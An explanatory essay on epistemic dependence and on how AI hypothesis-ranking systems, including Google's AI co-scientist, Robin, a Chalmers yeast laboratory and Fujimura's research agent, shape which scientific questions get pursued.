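# Who sets the research agenda when AI systems propose the hypotheses?

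## What is a research agenda, and what is epistemic dependence?

A research agenda is the set of problems that a scientist, laboratory or field spends time and money on, and the order in which they take them up. Scientists and their funders have mostly set it by judgement, since nobody can know in advance which problems will be worth the work. Over the last decade, AI systems have begun to supply some of that judgement by suggesting questions, ranking hypotheses and proposing experiments, often through computations that their users cannot follow. Researchers who act on such a suggestion depend on reasons they do not have and cannot fully check. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, and their classic account of it, from 1985, concerns physicists who depend on one another.

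Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* describes a small-scale example of the problem. Researchers at Imperial College London who study antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, wanted to know how certain genes move between bacteria. They asked AI co-scientist, a system Google built on its language model Gemini, and it returned a ranked list of hypotheses. The top hypothesis matched a mechanism the group had already confirmed by experiment but had not yet published. The researchers then assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses and reported that some of them opened new lines of work in their laboratories.

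The top hypothesis needed no further test from them, but the rest did, and every experiment uses staff, materials and months that could have gone to another. A laboratory without an AI system also has to leave most of its ideas untested, because a biologist can think up mechanisms much faster than anyone can test them.

### Five choices

A research agenda consists of five choices: the area, the question, the hypothesis, the method or experiment, and which results to report. At Imperial, the area was antimicrobial resistance and the question was how the genes spread. A hypothesis is one proposed answer, in this case a particular mechanism of transfer. Someone then has to choose an experiment that could show the mechanism at work or rule it out. Once the data are in, someone decides which results to publish.

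Before AI, these decisions lay with different people. Governments, charities and companies settled most areas when they divided their budgets. Reviewers, usually scientists from the same field, judged which proposed questions deserved a grant. Supervisors handed questions, and often hypotheses, to their students. Individual scientists designed experiments within whatever the grant and the equipment allowed, and they shared the decision about reporting with journal editors and referees. (Who ought to decide is an old quarrel, in which Michael Polanyi spoke for the freedom of scientists and Philip Kitcher for a say for the public.)

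Sometimes the choice of experiment shapes the wider research agenda. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives the example of particle colliders. The decision to build one can shape research agendas for several decades, and the facility may raise new questions. Published work also influences agendas, since scientists choose their next problem partly from what they read. Both scientists and AI systems that learn from the literature are drawing on a filtered sample. Khosrowi notes that funding, strategy and publication bias have kept many of the ideas researchers once considered out of published work.

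Khosrowi also separates tasks that set an agenda from tasks that execute one. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, executes an agenda, because people had already decided that protein structures were worth having. AI co-scientist comes closer to setting one, because it proposes what to investigate.

### Having an idea, working on it, believing it

Philosophers of science distinguish generating an idea, pursuing it and accepting it. In the early 1980s the Australian physicians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren generated an idea when they suspected that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers. Their evidence was weak at first, and no doctor was obliged to believe them, but it still made sense for them to pursue the idea by spending effort on it. Without that effort, the evidence that later led doctors to accept the idea would never have appeared.

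Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, note that most discussion of AI in science is about generating and accepting hypotheses. They suspect that AI may have its deepest effect on the stage in between, pursuit. The stages overlap. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, argues that generation and pursuit should both be judged by whether the resulting hypotheses are worth pursuing. By that standard, a program that printed ten thousand correct but trivial hypotheses would be a poor generator.

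The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the first economic account of choosing which hypotheses to test. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he remarked that disproving one hypothesis can take the working lives of several able people, while the number of possible hypotheses in physics is sometimes infinite. Inquiry would therefore be hopeless unless people could guess well enough for the true hypothesis to be among their first few tries. Peirce needed this assumption only for selecting what to test, since testing itself requires no gift for guessing. He thought people had shown such a gift in two subjects, mechanics and the ways in which humans and some animals think and feel, and he advised starting with the simplest hypothesis, partly because a simple one is easy to eliminate when it is wrong.

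Two years later, in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he turned this into a rule. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, scientists should test the quick one first, even if it seems much less likely. As an invented example, suppose the slow hypothesis has a 30% chance of being right. In the same month, a laboratory could run ten three-day tests. If each of those ten hypotheses has an independent 10% chance of being right, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

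Peirce distrusted estimates of likelihood, which he thought mostly subjective, and let them count only in extreme cases. To a man who claimed to turn lead into gold he would have replied that he had no time to make gold. Later philosophers have given likelihood a regular place. In the version that Fischer describes, one multiplies the possible gain in knowledge by the probability of achieving it and sets the product against the cost:

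expected epistemic gain = probability of success × size of the gain

If two experiments cost the same, the one with the larger expected gain in knowledge is better, and if their expected gains are equal, the cheaper one is better. When both differ, someone has to decide how much money a gain in knowledge is worth, and Fischer concedes that general guidelines for comparing one such gain with another are very limited. A program can calculate the expected gain, but it needs a figure for the size of the gain, and whoever supplies that figure has already made much of the choice.

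A research agenda can also shift because some topics become easier to study, even if nobody decides that it should. Ting and colleagues expect AI tools to make some laborious topics easier, and they worry that scientists will drift towards those topics and away from important ones, especially if they have never spelled out their criteria for choosing topics.

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, started from a different problem. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could gather enough support to rival it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he therefore distinguished the context of acceptance from the context of pursuit. In the context of acceptance, scientists choose which theory to treat as if it were true, and they should favour the one that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance. In the context of pursuit, they choose what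 to work on, and the rate of progress matters. For example, an old research tradition might have solved a hundred problems, but only one in the last five years, while a young one has solved ten, all in those five years. On Laudan's view, a scientist may accept the old tradition and reasonably work on the young one.

Laudan's measure depends on a research tradition's track record, so it can't be applied to a hypothesis that a program has just generated. Peirce's questions about cost are more useful for a list like Imperial's.

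### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked what happens when a scientist cannot judge for himself. Suppose that a cancer researcher has studied the evidence that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. Her neighbour has read none of it but has good reason to think that she has. Hardwig held that the neighbour then has good reason to believe that laetrile does not work. This reason is not itself evidence about laetrile, since the case against the drug grows no stronger when one more person learns that the researcher has the evidence. If people cite each other in a chain, the chain must end with someone who has the evidence itself.

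The neighbour may be unable to carry out a trial, judge its quality or even follow the statistics. Hardwig still counted the neighbour's belief as rational, because otherwise the more a culture knows, the less rational its members would be. He also concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, since a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Many philosophers disliked this conclusion. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but the layman then has to rely on the second expert too. Hardwig did allow the layman to refuse to defer where he has grounds to suspect bias or lying, and accepted that when the best experts disagree, the layman has no rational way to pick a side.

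He went on to say that scientists are in the neighbour's position for most of their working lives. His example was a 1983 paper with 99 authors from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

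Hardwig saw two ways to defend the claim that someone knew the result. One is that a person can know something vicariously, without holding the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the group is the knower, so a physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". He left the choice to his readers, though he thought the second might be easier to accept.

Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), dealt with the trust that holds such a chain together. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, connect it with the vicarious answer, that individuals do know, on the basis of trust. The trust is in a colleague's character, including her honesty as well as her competence. Hardwig argued that fear of punishment does not make such trust unnecessary, because sanctions for fraud are often absent or ineffective.

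Critics have replied that the neighbour is better placed than Hardwig supposed. He can see whether several sources agree, whether the researcher seems sincere, and how often experts of her kind turn out to be right, all of which is indirect evidence. Miller and Freiman report an answer from Miller's earlier work, in which a scientist takes a colleague's word on two occasions. The first time, the colleague has sound data. The second time, her data are defective but she announces a discovery anyway, as scientists often do. The listener has the same evidence of her trustworthiness both times, yet he gains knowledge only the first time, so the difference must lie in the evidence she holds, outside his own mind. This seems right about where the justification lies, but it does not yet show that the listener has to *trust* her.

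### Testimony, reliance, trust and opacity

In philosophy, testimony means coming to believe something because a speaker says so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is in Arkansas because Mary says so. If a card from Joan then arrives with an Arkansas postmark, the believer depends much less on Mary.

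Relying on something means expecting it to perform, and trusting someone also means holding that person answerable. A chemist relies on her balance to show the correct weight, and she recalibrates it if it is off. If her assistant invents the weights, she has a complaint against him, and he owes her an explanation. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, quotes a senior scientist who wrote of betrayal after discovering that a junior colleague had made data up. She had stopped reviewing his original data after some exciting first results.

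Machery draws the line differently. Trusting a scientist, for him, means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to have such reasons and is trying to. He compares this reliance to a baseball manager's reliance on hitters. Ty Cobb, whose career batting average of .366 Machery gives as the record, failed more often than he succeeded, but a manager would have been foolish to leave him out. Machery concludes that science can do without trust, because a researcher can act on a colleague's report while believing merely that it might be right. He denies only that scientists must trust one another, not that they usually do, and this is a fair point against Hardwig. For software, though, answerability is the more useful test, because reliance in Machery's sense assumes someone who is trying to have good reasons, and it is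 far from clear what a program tries to do.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulation, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person when that person does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. For example, a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values, might be used to rank chemical compounds. A user may be able to print every one of those values and still not know why one compound came first. Opacity is relative to the person, so the electronics of the balance are opaque to the chemist but not to the engineer who designed them. Some AI systems are as opaque to their engineers as to their users. Hardwig's chain had to end with someone who has the evidence, and philosophers of testimony disagree about whether a program can fill that role.

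### What to believe and what to look at

A scientist can depend on an AI system for what to believe or for what to investigate. A biologist who accepts a predicted protein structure as correct and plans her next experiment around it depends on the system for what to believe. A laboratory that works down a system's ranked list of hypotheses depends on it for what to investigate, and need not believe any of the hypotheses yet. Hardwig wrote about belief, but one can stretch his argument to cover the choice of what to investigate, since "this hypothesis deserves a month's work" is also a claim that people accept on someone else's word. However, that claim rests on guesses about gains, odds and costs, which are much harder to check than the weight of a sample.

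Mistakes are harder to notice with dependence for attention, although it looks like the safer sort because a proposed hypothesis still has to be tested. Peirce said that abduction, his name for the step of proposing a hypothesis to explain a fact, "commits us to nothing" and only places the hypothesis on a docket of cases to be tried. If the predicted structure is wrong, researchers may find out when a drug designed to fit it fails to bind, but no experiment fails because the best hypothesis was left off the list. Researchers learn from a test whether the hypothesis they chose holds up, but they don't learn whether another would have been a better use of the month. Peirce expected the vast majority of possible hypotheses to stay unexamined for good.

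## How do AI systems propose and rank hypotheses?

Research recommenders are AI systems that predict discoveries or suggest questions, hypotheses or experiments to researchers. Any system that ranks hypotheses needs a rule for doing so, and someone has to choose that rule. It might favour ideas that scientists are about to reach anyway, ideas they would probably miss, ideas that a professor finds interesting, or ideas that a language model picks when it compares two proposals. Two systems that draw on the same papers can therefore send a laboratory in opposite directions. The earliest precursor of these systems relied on little more than published literature.

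### Swanson's missing link

In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of medical papers whose authors seemed unaware of each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), no publication had directly connected fish oil with Raynaud's. Swanson combined the two findings and proposed that fish oil might help. Three years later, a small controlled trial found that it improved cold tolerance in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease.

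This method, literature-based discovery, looks for cases where some papers connect A (fish oil) with B (blood viscosity), others connect B with C (Raynaud's), and none connects A with C. The chain gives someone a reason to run a trial, but the step from A to C isn't a valid deduction. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or the viscosity might be a result of the disease rather than a cause.

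Swanson himself chose the criterion, which selects pairs of subjects that the literature connects only through an intermediate term. Far too many pairs meet it, because a broad term such as "blood" connects almost everything in medicine to almost everything else. Later programs ranked the candidates, for example by counting the intermediate terms that two subjects share, but people still had to throw out the useless candidates.

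### Predicting what scientists will do

Krenn and colleagues (2023) turned the search for gaps into a forecasting contest called Science4Cast. They built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 papers on AI, linking two concepts if a paper mentioned them together. Contestants received the network as it stood in one year and had to predict which unlinked pairs would gain a link over the next few years, a task called link prediction. The best entries relied on hand-picked features, such as how many neighbours two concepts share, and beat the entries in which a neural network learned the features.

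The organisers chose a criterion that is easy to score, because predictions can be checked against later papers. A pair of concepts ranks high if scientists are likely to combine them soon. This makes sense for a forecast, but it's an odd basis for advice, since a perfect program would suggest only what scientists were about to do without it. A link also counts as a success once a paper mentions both concepts, even if combining them produced nothing useful.

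Sourati and Evans, in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), added scientists to the network. Their version is a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of nodes, and each paper is a link that joins its authors, the materials it discusses and the properties it attributes to those materials. The program then takes many random walks. One walk might go from a property such as thermoelectricity (the conversion of heat into electric current) to a paper about it, to one of that paper's authors, to another of her papers, and then to a material. Materials that often appear near a property in these walks get a high score for it. A material can score well because someone who knows the property also knows the material, even if no paper has yet discussed the two together.

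With this information about who knows what, the program predicted future discoveries up to 400% more accurately than one that used research content alone. Sourati and Evans attribute the gain to its ability to predict the scientists' own guesses. They then modified the program so that it could rank ideas lower if experts were likely to think of them. The modified version scores each candidate on its plausibility, given the content of the literature, and its distance from the people who might think of it. The user decides how much weight the distance gets.

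In an invented example, material X scores 0.9 for plausibility and 0.1 for distance, while material Y scores 0.7 and 0.8. X ranks first if distance has no weight. If the two scores have equal weight, Y ranks first, with an average of 0.75 against 0.5 for X. The user has changed the order by changing the weight on distance, even though the literature and the scientists are the same. Sourati and Evans call the remote ideas "alien". Their ranking favours neglected ideas, which is attractive if other people will study the accessible ones anyway. But scientists may have left a material alone for good reasons that they never published.

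SciMuse, a system by Gu and Krenn, relied on a survey of scientists instead of the historical record. It used a network of concepts from the literature and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write research ideas for individual scientists based on their publications. Then 110 research group leaders, mostly from Germany's Max Planck Society, rated about 4,400 of these ideas for interest on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly 25% received a 4 or a 5. Gu and Krenn trained a neural network on the ratings to predict which ideas will score well, and they also tried having a language model rank the ideas without seeing any ratings.

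Here the criterion is how interesting an established scientist finds a short proposal. This is closer to judging whether an idea is worth pursuing than counting future papers is. But the ratings are still first reactions from people who didn't have to give up a month of laboratory time for the ideas they liked. Training a program on these ratings also builds senior researchers' preferences into it, including any preference for ideas that resemble their own work.

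### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist does more of the work. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and the system generates hypotheses, criticises them, ranks them and rewrites the best. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's agents, which are copies of Gemini with different instructions. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, together with the paper on Robin, a system discussed below (Nature Asia, 2026).

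One agent searches the web and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates among experts. A second acts as a peer reviewer. It discards obvious failures, looks for earlier publications and breaks hypotheses into assumptions that it can check separately. A third runs the tournament, in which the model picks the better of two hypotheses at a time. A fourth groups similar hypotheses. A fifth combines or simplifies the leading ones and enters the new versions in the tournament. A sixth summarises recurring criticisms, and the system adds this summary to every agent's instructions for the next round.

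Google's default criteria are that a hypothesis should fit the scientist's goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. Scientists can add their own criteria, and the system also derives some from the wording of the goal. None of the five defaults covers how much anyone would learn from the answer or what it would cost to get it, although these are two of the three quantities in the formula for expected epistemic gain. A scientist who wants the system to consider them has to write them into the goal.

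In practice, "novel" means that the system's search found no match. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewing agent already published ideas, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. They acknowledge that the system, which relies on open-access literature, may miss earlier work behind paywalls and has little access to negative results. A hypothesis that several laboratories had tested and abandoned without publishing could therefore look new.

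### One Elo update

The tournament keeps score with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the system first calculates how likely A is to win, given the current ratings R:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

It then adjusts A's rating according to the result:

new R_A = R_A + K × (result − expected score of A)

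The result is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if it picks B. K limits how much a single match can change a rating. Each new hypothesis in the AI co-scientist starts with a rating of 1200. The other numbers here are illustrative and use a K of 32, a common value in chess.

Suppose hypothesis A enters at 1200 and hypothesis B has climbed to 1400. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If the judge picks A, A gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while B falls to 1376. If the judge picks B, A drops only 8 points, to 1192, because its expected score was already low.

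The formula's only information about the hypotheses is which one the judge picks in each match, so over many matches the ranking comes to reflect the judge's preferences. If the judge picks A over B in three matches out of four, and the two meet often enough, their ratings move apart until the formula also gives A a three-in-four chance of winning. That happens at a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. The gap is the same whether the judge picks A because it is true or because it is better written.

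Some of the model's preferences have nothing to do with science. Gottweis and colleagues found that when the model was simply told to compare two hypotheses, it tended to favour the second. Telling it to stage a debate first reduced this bias considerably. The system now uses debates of several turns for the leading hypotheses and a single comparison per match for lower-ranked ones.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computing time. This alone shows only that the judge rated later hypotheses higher, so Gottweis and colleagues also tested the ratings on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is a useful check on whether the ratings identify correct answers, but it can't show whether they identify the hypotheses most worth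 a month of work, because there is no answer key for that.

People also come back in after the tournament. When the goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system handed 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists. They chose five, with a preference for drugs that act on several disease pathways at once, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. In a second run, the system looked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three from its list, and one of them worked. The final selection thus reflected the oncologists' criteria as well as the tournament's. (A caption in the paper claims that experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses, which is hard to square with four successes among eight drugs.)

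### The Imperial case

In the system's best-known test, at Imperial, its top hypothesis matched the group's unpublished finding. The finding concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, which is a shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Bacterial chromosomes contain stretches of DNA that use phages to move between bacteria. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), builds its own capsids but has no tails. These islands can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Their presence in several species of bacteria is puzzling because a phage's tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts.

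José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues had found that cf-PICI capsids can join tails from different phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. They gave the AI co-scientist a short background and asked how the same cf-PICIs come to occur in different species. Two days later, it proposed that cf-PICIs expand their host range by interacting with various phage tails.

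The result was unpublished, so in one sense the system reached the answer independently, as Gottweis and colleagues say, but Penadés's group had already published most of the pieces. A 2023 paper by Alqurainy, Penadés and colleagues reported in its title that a widespread family of these islands steals phage tails to spread. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the system had this paper among its material. At the time of the paper, the researchers thought that the islands took tails only from phages in the same cell. They later discovered that capsids could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told Le Page that everything needed for the answer was already in print, but in separate pieces.

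The remaining step was therefore fairly short, from the idea that these islands take tails to the idea that they take them from many phages and cross between species this way. It wasn't trivial, because the specialists had missed it for a while. Le Page suggested that the system may have found it by overlooking the apparent restriction that had held the researchers back. If so, the system benefited from not sharing one of their assumptions, but a system that overlooks restrictions will also produce hypotheses that a specialist is right to reject.

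The two days covered only the time the system took to produce a proposal. Penadés and his colleagues ran the experiments that showed the proposal to be right, and they also chose the question. They already knew that it had an interesting answer, and scientists at the start of a project do not have that guidance. The case is good evidence that the system can complete a pattern in the literature and rank the result first, but it is little evidence of what the system would do with a question that might turn out to be a dead end.

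### Robin

Robin needs even less to start with. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built this AI scientist as a system of agents that carries a study through several stages. The user types in the name of a disease. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test, or assay, of whether a drug affects it. A language model compared the ten proposals in pairs, and the winner was an assay of how well cells behind the retina engulf and clear debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve this process. A language model ranked the drugs in a second tournament, using criteria written by FutureHouse's researchers: the strength of the scientific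 rationale, the drug's pharmacological profile and the methods of the supporting studies.

The first tournament influenced the agenda more because it determined which part of the disease to target and eliminated the other nine mechanisms. Every drug on the later list was a candidate for the same assay.

Human researchers tested the five top-ranked candidates in the laboratory, using fluorescent beads instead of the natural debris Robin had suggested, because the beads were available. One candidate, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme known as ROCK. After Robin's agents analysed the data, Robin proposed more drugs and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin's data agent calculated that ripasudil raised the clearance of debris 7.5-fold over the control, while a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both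 analyses showed an improvement, but a laboratory might reasonably put much more money into ripasudil if it believed the larger figure.

The 2025 preprint claimed that Robin automated "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and had identified a novel treatment. The abstract of the *Nature* version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), more cautiously claims automation of hypothesis generation and data analysis in experimental biology, and refers to promising therapeutic candidates. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), also presents the system as a first for biological discovery.

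Ghareeb and colleagues also traced the idea of using Y-27632. Robin's search had found a single paper in which the compound improved clearance in sluggish retinal cells from human donors. In a commentary on both *Nature* papers, which Clinical Laboratory International summarises, the computational biologist Olivier Elemento observed that the hypotheses that held up in the laboratory largely recombine facts already in the literature. Swanson's proposal about fish oil did that too, and it was still worth testing. But a ranking that rewards strong support in earlier papers, as Robin's does, puts a drug that nobody has written about at a serious disadvantage.

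### The yeast laboratory

A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closest to automating the whole research cycle. Its predecessor was Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. According to King, Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements and chose experiments that would distinguish between them. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, which also studies yeast and uses logic but chooses its hypotheses differently.

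One system starts from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which chemicals harm a strain that lacks a certain gene. A program searches these facts for recurring patterns and writes each one as a short logical rule. The search produced 735 rules, including one that picks out strains that have become less resistant to lithium.

The next step links the rules to older measurements of amino acid levels inside 4,678 yeast strains, each with one gene deleted. A linear regression estimates how strongly fitting a rule is associated with a high or low level of each amino acid. Strains that fit the lithium rule, for example, tend to contain little arginine, which suggests that extra arginine might restore their resistance. The regression produced 1,933 such hypotheses for 16 amino acids.

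The system ranks hypotheses by regression weight and tests the top one for an amino acid. Hypotheses with a strong statistical association in existing data therefore rank highest. Brunnsåker and colleagues chose this rule and several others that shape the list before the ranking. They included only effects that their equipment could test, and started the search for patterns from the 25 genes with the most recorded effects. Starting there is a sensible way to find patterns, but those are the genes that biologists have already described most fully.

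After a hypothesis is chosen, language models plan the experiment. The Russian news report *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) describes how one agent based on GPT-4o drafts the experiment, a second picks the best version and a third translates it into instructions for the machines. The robots then grow the yeast for about 20 hours and measure the results. People still prepared stock solutions, moved some plates between machines and checked the plans for safety.

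The published table lists nine hypotheses on five amino acids and one related compound. Three of the nine predicted the change in resistance correctly. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast, as predicted, and glutamate did the same for spermine, a compound that cells produce themselves. But the glutamate level inside the cells did not clearly rise, so another substance that the cells make from glutamate may be responsible. The system had also predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to concentrated sugar, but lysine protected the cells.

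The third success came from following up a failed prediction. A new regression on the results ranked other substances that might affect resistance to formic acid, and the system chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate partly rescued the cells. The ninth hypothesis didn't need a new experiment because the database already contained suitable data from an earlier control experiment. Those data didn't support the hypothesis.

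Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond the definition of its scope and limitations. That exception is large, because the scope includes the organism, the type of question, the databases and the ranking rule, which together fix most of the agenda before the robots start work. In the university's press release, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), King says that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities.

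### Which steps leave a readable record

A biologist can find out why the yeast system tested arginine and caffeine by reading the logical rule, looking up the strains it covers and recalculating the regression weight that ranked the hypothesis first. Swanson's chain is just as open, since each link is a paper that anyone can check. In both cases, a critic can point to the exact step that seems wrong.

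The forecasting systems are harder to follow. A count of shared neighbours in a concept network is easy to understand, but a trained model that combines many such counts is less so. In Sourati and Evans's system, someone could list the walks that brought a material close to a property, but the coordinates that the program learns from these walks have no individual meaning. SciMuse is opaque partly because group leaders rated ideas with numbers and gave no reasons, and a neural network trained on those ratings can't recover the reasons.

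The AI co-scientist and Robin produce far more text. Scientists using the AI co-scientist can read its reviews, its debates and the explanation for a verdict. Google has published the agents' instructions and an outline of the program's logic, but not the full code. Robin writes a report on each drug, and its data agent saves its analysis code. To investigate why one analysis of ripasudil gave 7.5 and the other 1.75, a reader can compare how each sorted the cells.

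There is no equivalent for the verdicts themselves. Even the engineers who built a language model cannot tell why it chose one assay over another. The same model generates the explanation that comes with the verdict, and that explanation may not describe what determined the choice. People also give reasons that were not their real ones, but a colleague can question them further. The tournament then combines many such verdicts into a single number, which looks more exact than the judgements behind it.

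In Robin, the analysis of an experiment is easier to reconstruct than the decision to run it. In the Chalmers system, the choice of hypothesis is open to inspection, but the design of the experiment is harder to reconstruct because language models produce it. The laboratory stores every query and response, but these records don't show how the models arrived at their output. When the models added possible biological mechanisms without being asked, Brunnsåker and colleagues could say only that these probably came from knowledge latent in the models.

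The ranking is readable, but the hypotheses are simple ones, in which more or less of one substance changes resistance to another. When Brunnsåker and colleagues tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong or misinterpreted how the conditions were related.

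## Which research choices have people handed over so far?

In almost every case published in 2025 and 2026, people still chose the research area. They handed over much more of the work on hypotheses and experiments, and in Fujimura's study AI agents picked the question too. Most of the evidence comes from people who build or test these systems, and some comes from companies describing their own products.

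### The area

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built The AI Scientist to generate ideas in machine learning, test them and write papers. Its users still choose the field. Its developers describe it as working "within a user-specified machine learning research subfield" (quoted in Fujimura, 2026, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*). Google's AI co-scientist likewise starts from a goal that a scientist has written.

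In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work, and OpenAI says they "still set our research priorities".

In the same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its language model, Claude, "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. The index also doesn't measure control of the agenda. An agent can lead a project that a manager picked, so the index could rise much further without Claude choosing any research area.

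Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, recorded how much the choice of area matters when a coding agent, a program that writes and runs its own code, does research. The agent had a long document of instructions and had to think up a question, carry out a study on a laptop and write a paper. Fujimura revised the instructions over 13 development runs and noted what the agent proposed each time.

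Fujimura specified no field for the first run. The agent listed two candidate questions, chose a variant of a classic probability puzzle about shared birthdays, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. For the next nine runs, Fujimura set the field to computer science. By the last of these, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage or caching. The instructions had limited the agent's storage and computing time, and Fujimura suspects that it took its topics from those limits.

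Small changes in the instructions' wording coincided with large changes in the subjects the models proposed. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mostly questions about language models and research practice (16 of 19 in one run). Fujimura later changed the named readers to researchers and practitioners in the field. In the next run, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol proposed no questions about AI or research practice, down from four the time before.

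The biggest shift came in the eleventh run, when Fujimura removed computer science from the instructions and added a hint that the agent might use open data to look at societal problems. The model was the same as in the two previous runs, but 14 of 15 candidates now concerned societal problems. The agent had just written a paper about caches, and it went on to study how to monitor drinking water for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

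The change can't be attributed to the hint alone, because the same revision also told the agent not to derive topics from its resource limits and named a different readership. Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the hint, and describes all of this as observation, since the model and other parts of the instructions also changed between runs. The model also mattered. Given a similar area two runs later, Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, which gpt-6.1-sol had not used at all. Still, a shift of 14 candidates out of 15 is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that whoever writes the first few sentences of the instructions can steer the agenda without fully intending to.

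### The question

After the development runs, Fujimura set the research area as a new technology applied to a societal problem, froze the instructions, and reported five runs in which the agent chose its own question. In each run, the agent first wrote down three obvious candidates. It then listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024 and searched for people outside computer science whose decisions these technologies might improve, which gave it at least twelve more questions.

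The agent had instructions to revise or drop a question if its answer followed from definitions, if someone had already applied the technology to the problem, or if no public data existed to check the answer. The agent scored the candidates for qualities such as impact, novelty and feasibility, and sent the top five to a second model, GPT-6 Astra, for criticism. Choosing a question took 33 to 72 minutes, and no person gave research advice.

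The five runs produced 77 candidates in nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage. The questions the agent chose were far more alike. Four of the five studies used AlphaEarth, a public dataset that condenses a year of satellite observations of each place into a short list of numbers. The agent had listed AlphaEarth among its technologies in all five runs, although it had been told not to look at earlier runs. Each run's first obvious candidate was about heat, and the last two studies relied on the same American inventory of wetlands.

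Fujimura attributes this partly to the rules. If a study needs a recent technology, public outputs from it and public data to check them against, only a few well-documented resources qualify. In one run, the second-highest-scoring question was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped the question because it could not get the software. Scientists also study what they have data for, and Fujimura did not test whether people given the same rules would choose more varied topics.

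The critic raised 21 to 26 points per run, and the agent accepted most of them, but the critic never changed which question the agent chose. A change was unlikely because the instructions barred the agent from basing its choice on the critic's rankings or new topics. The criticism did improve the studies. In one on Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and check its estimates with the same map, which would have hidden the map's errors. After the critique, it used farmers' declarations instead.

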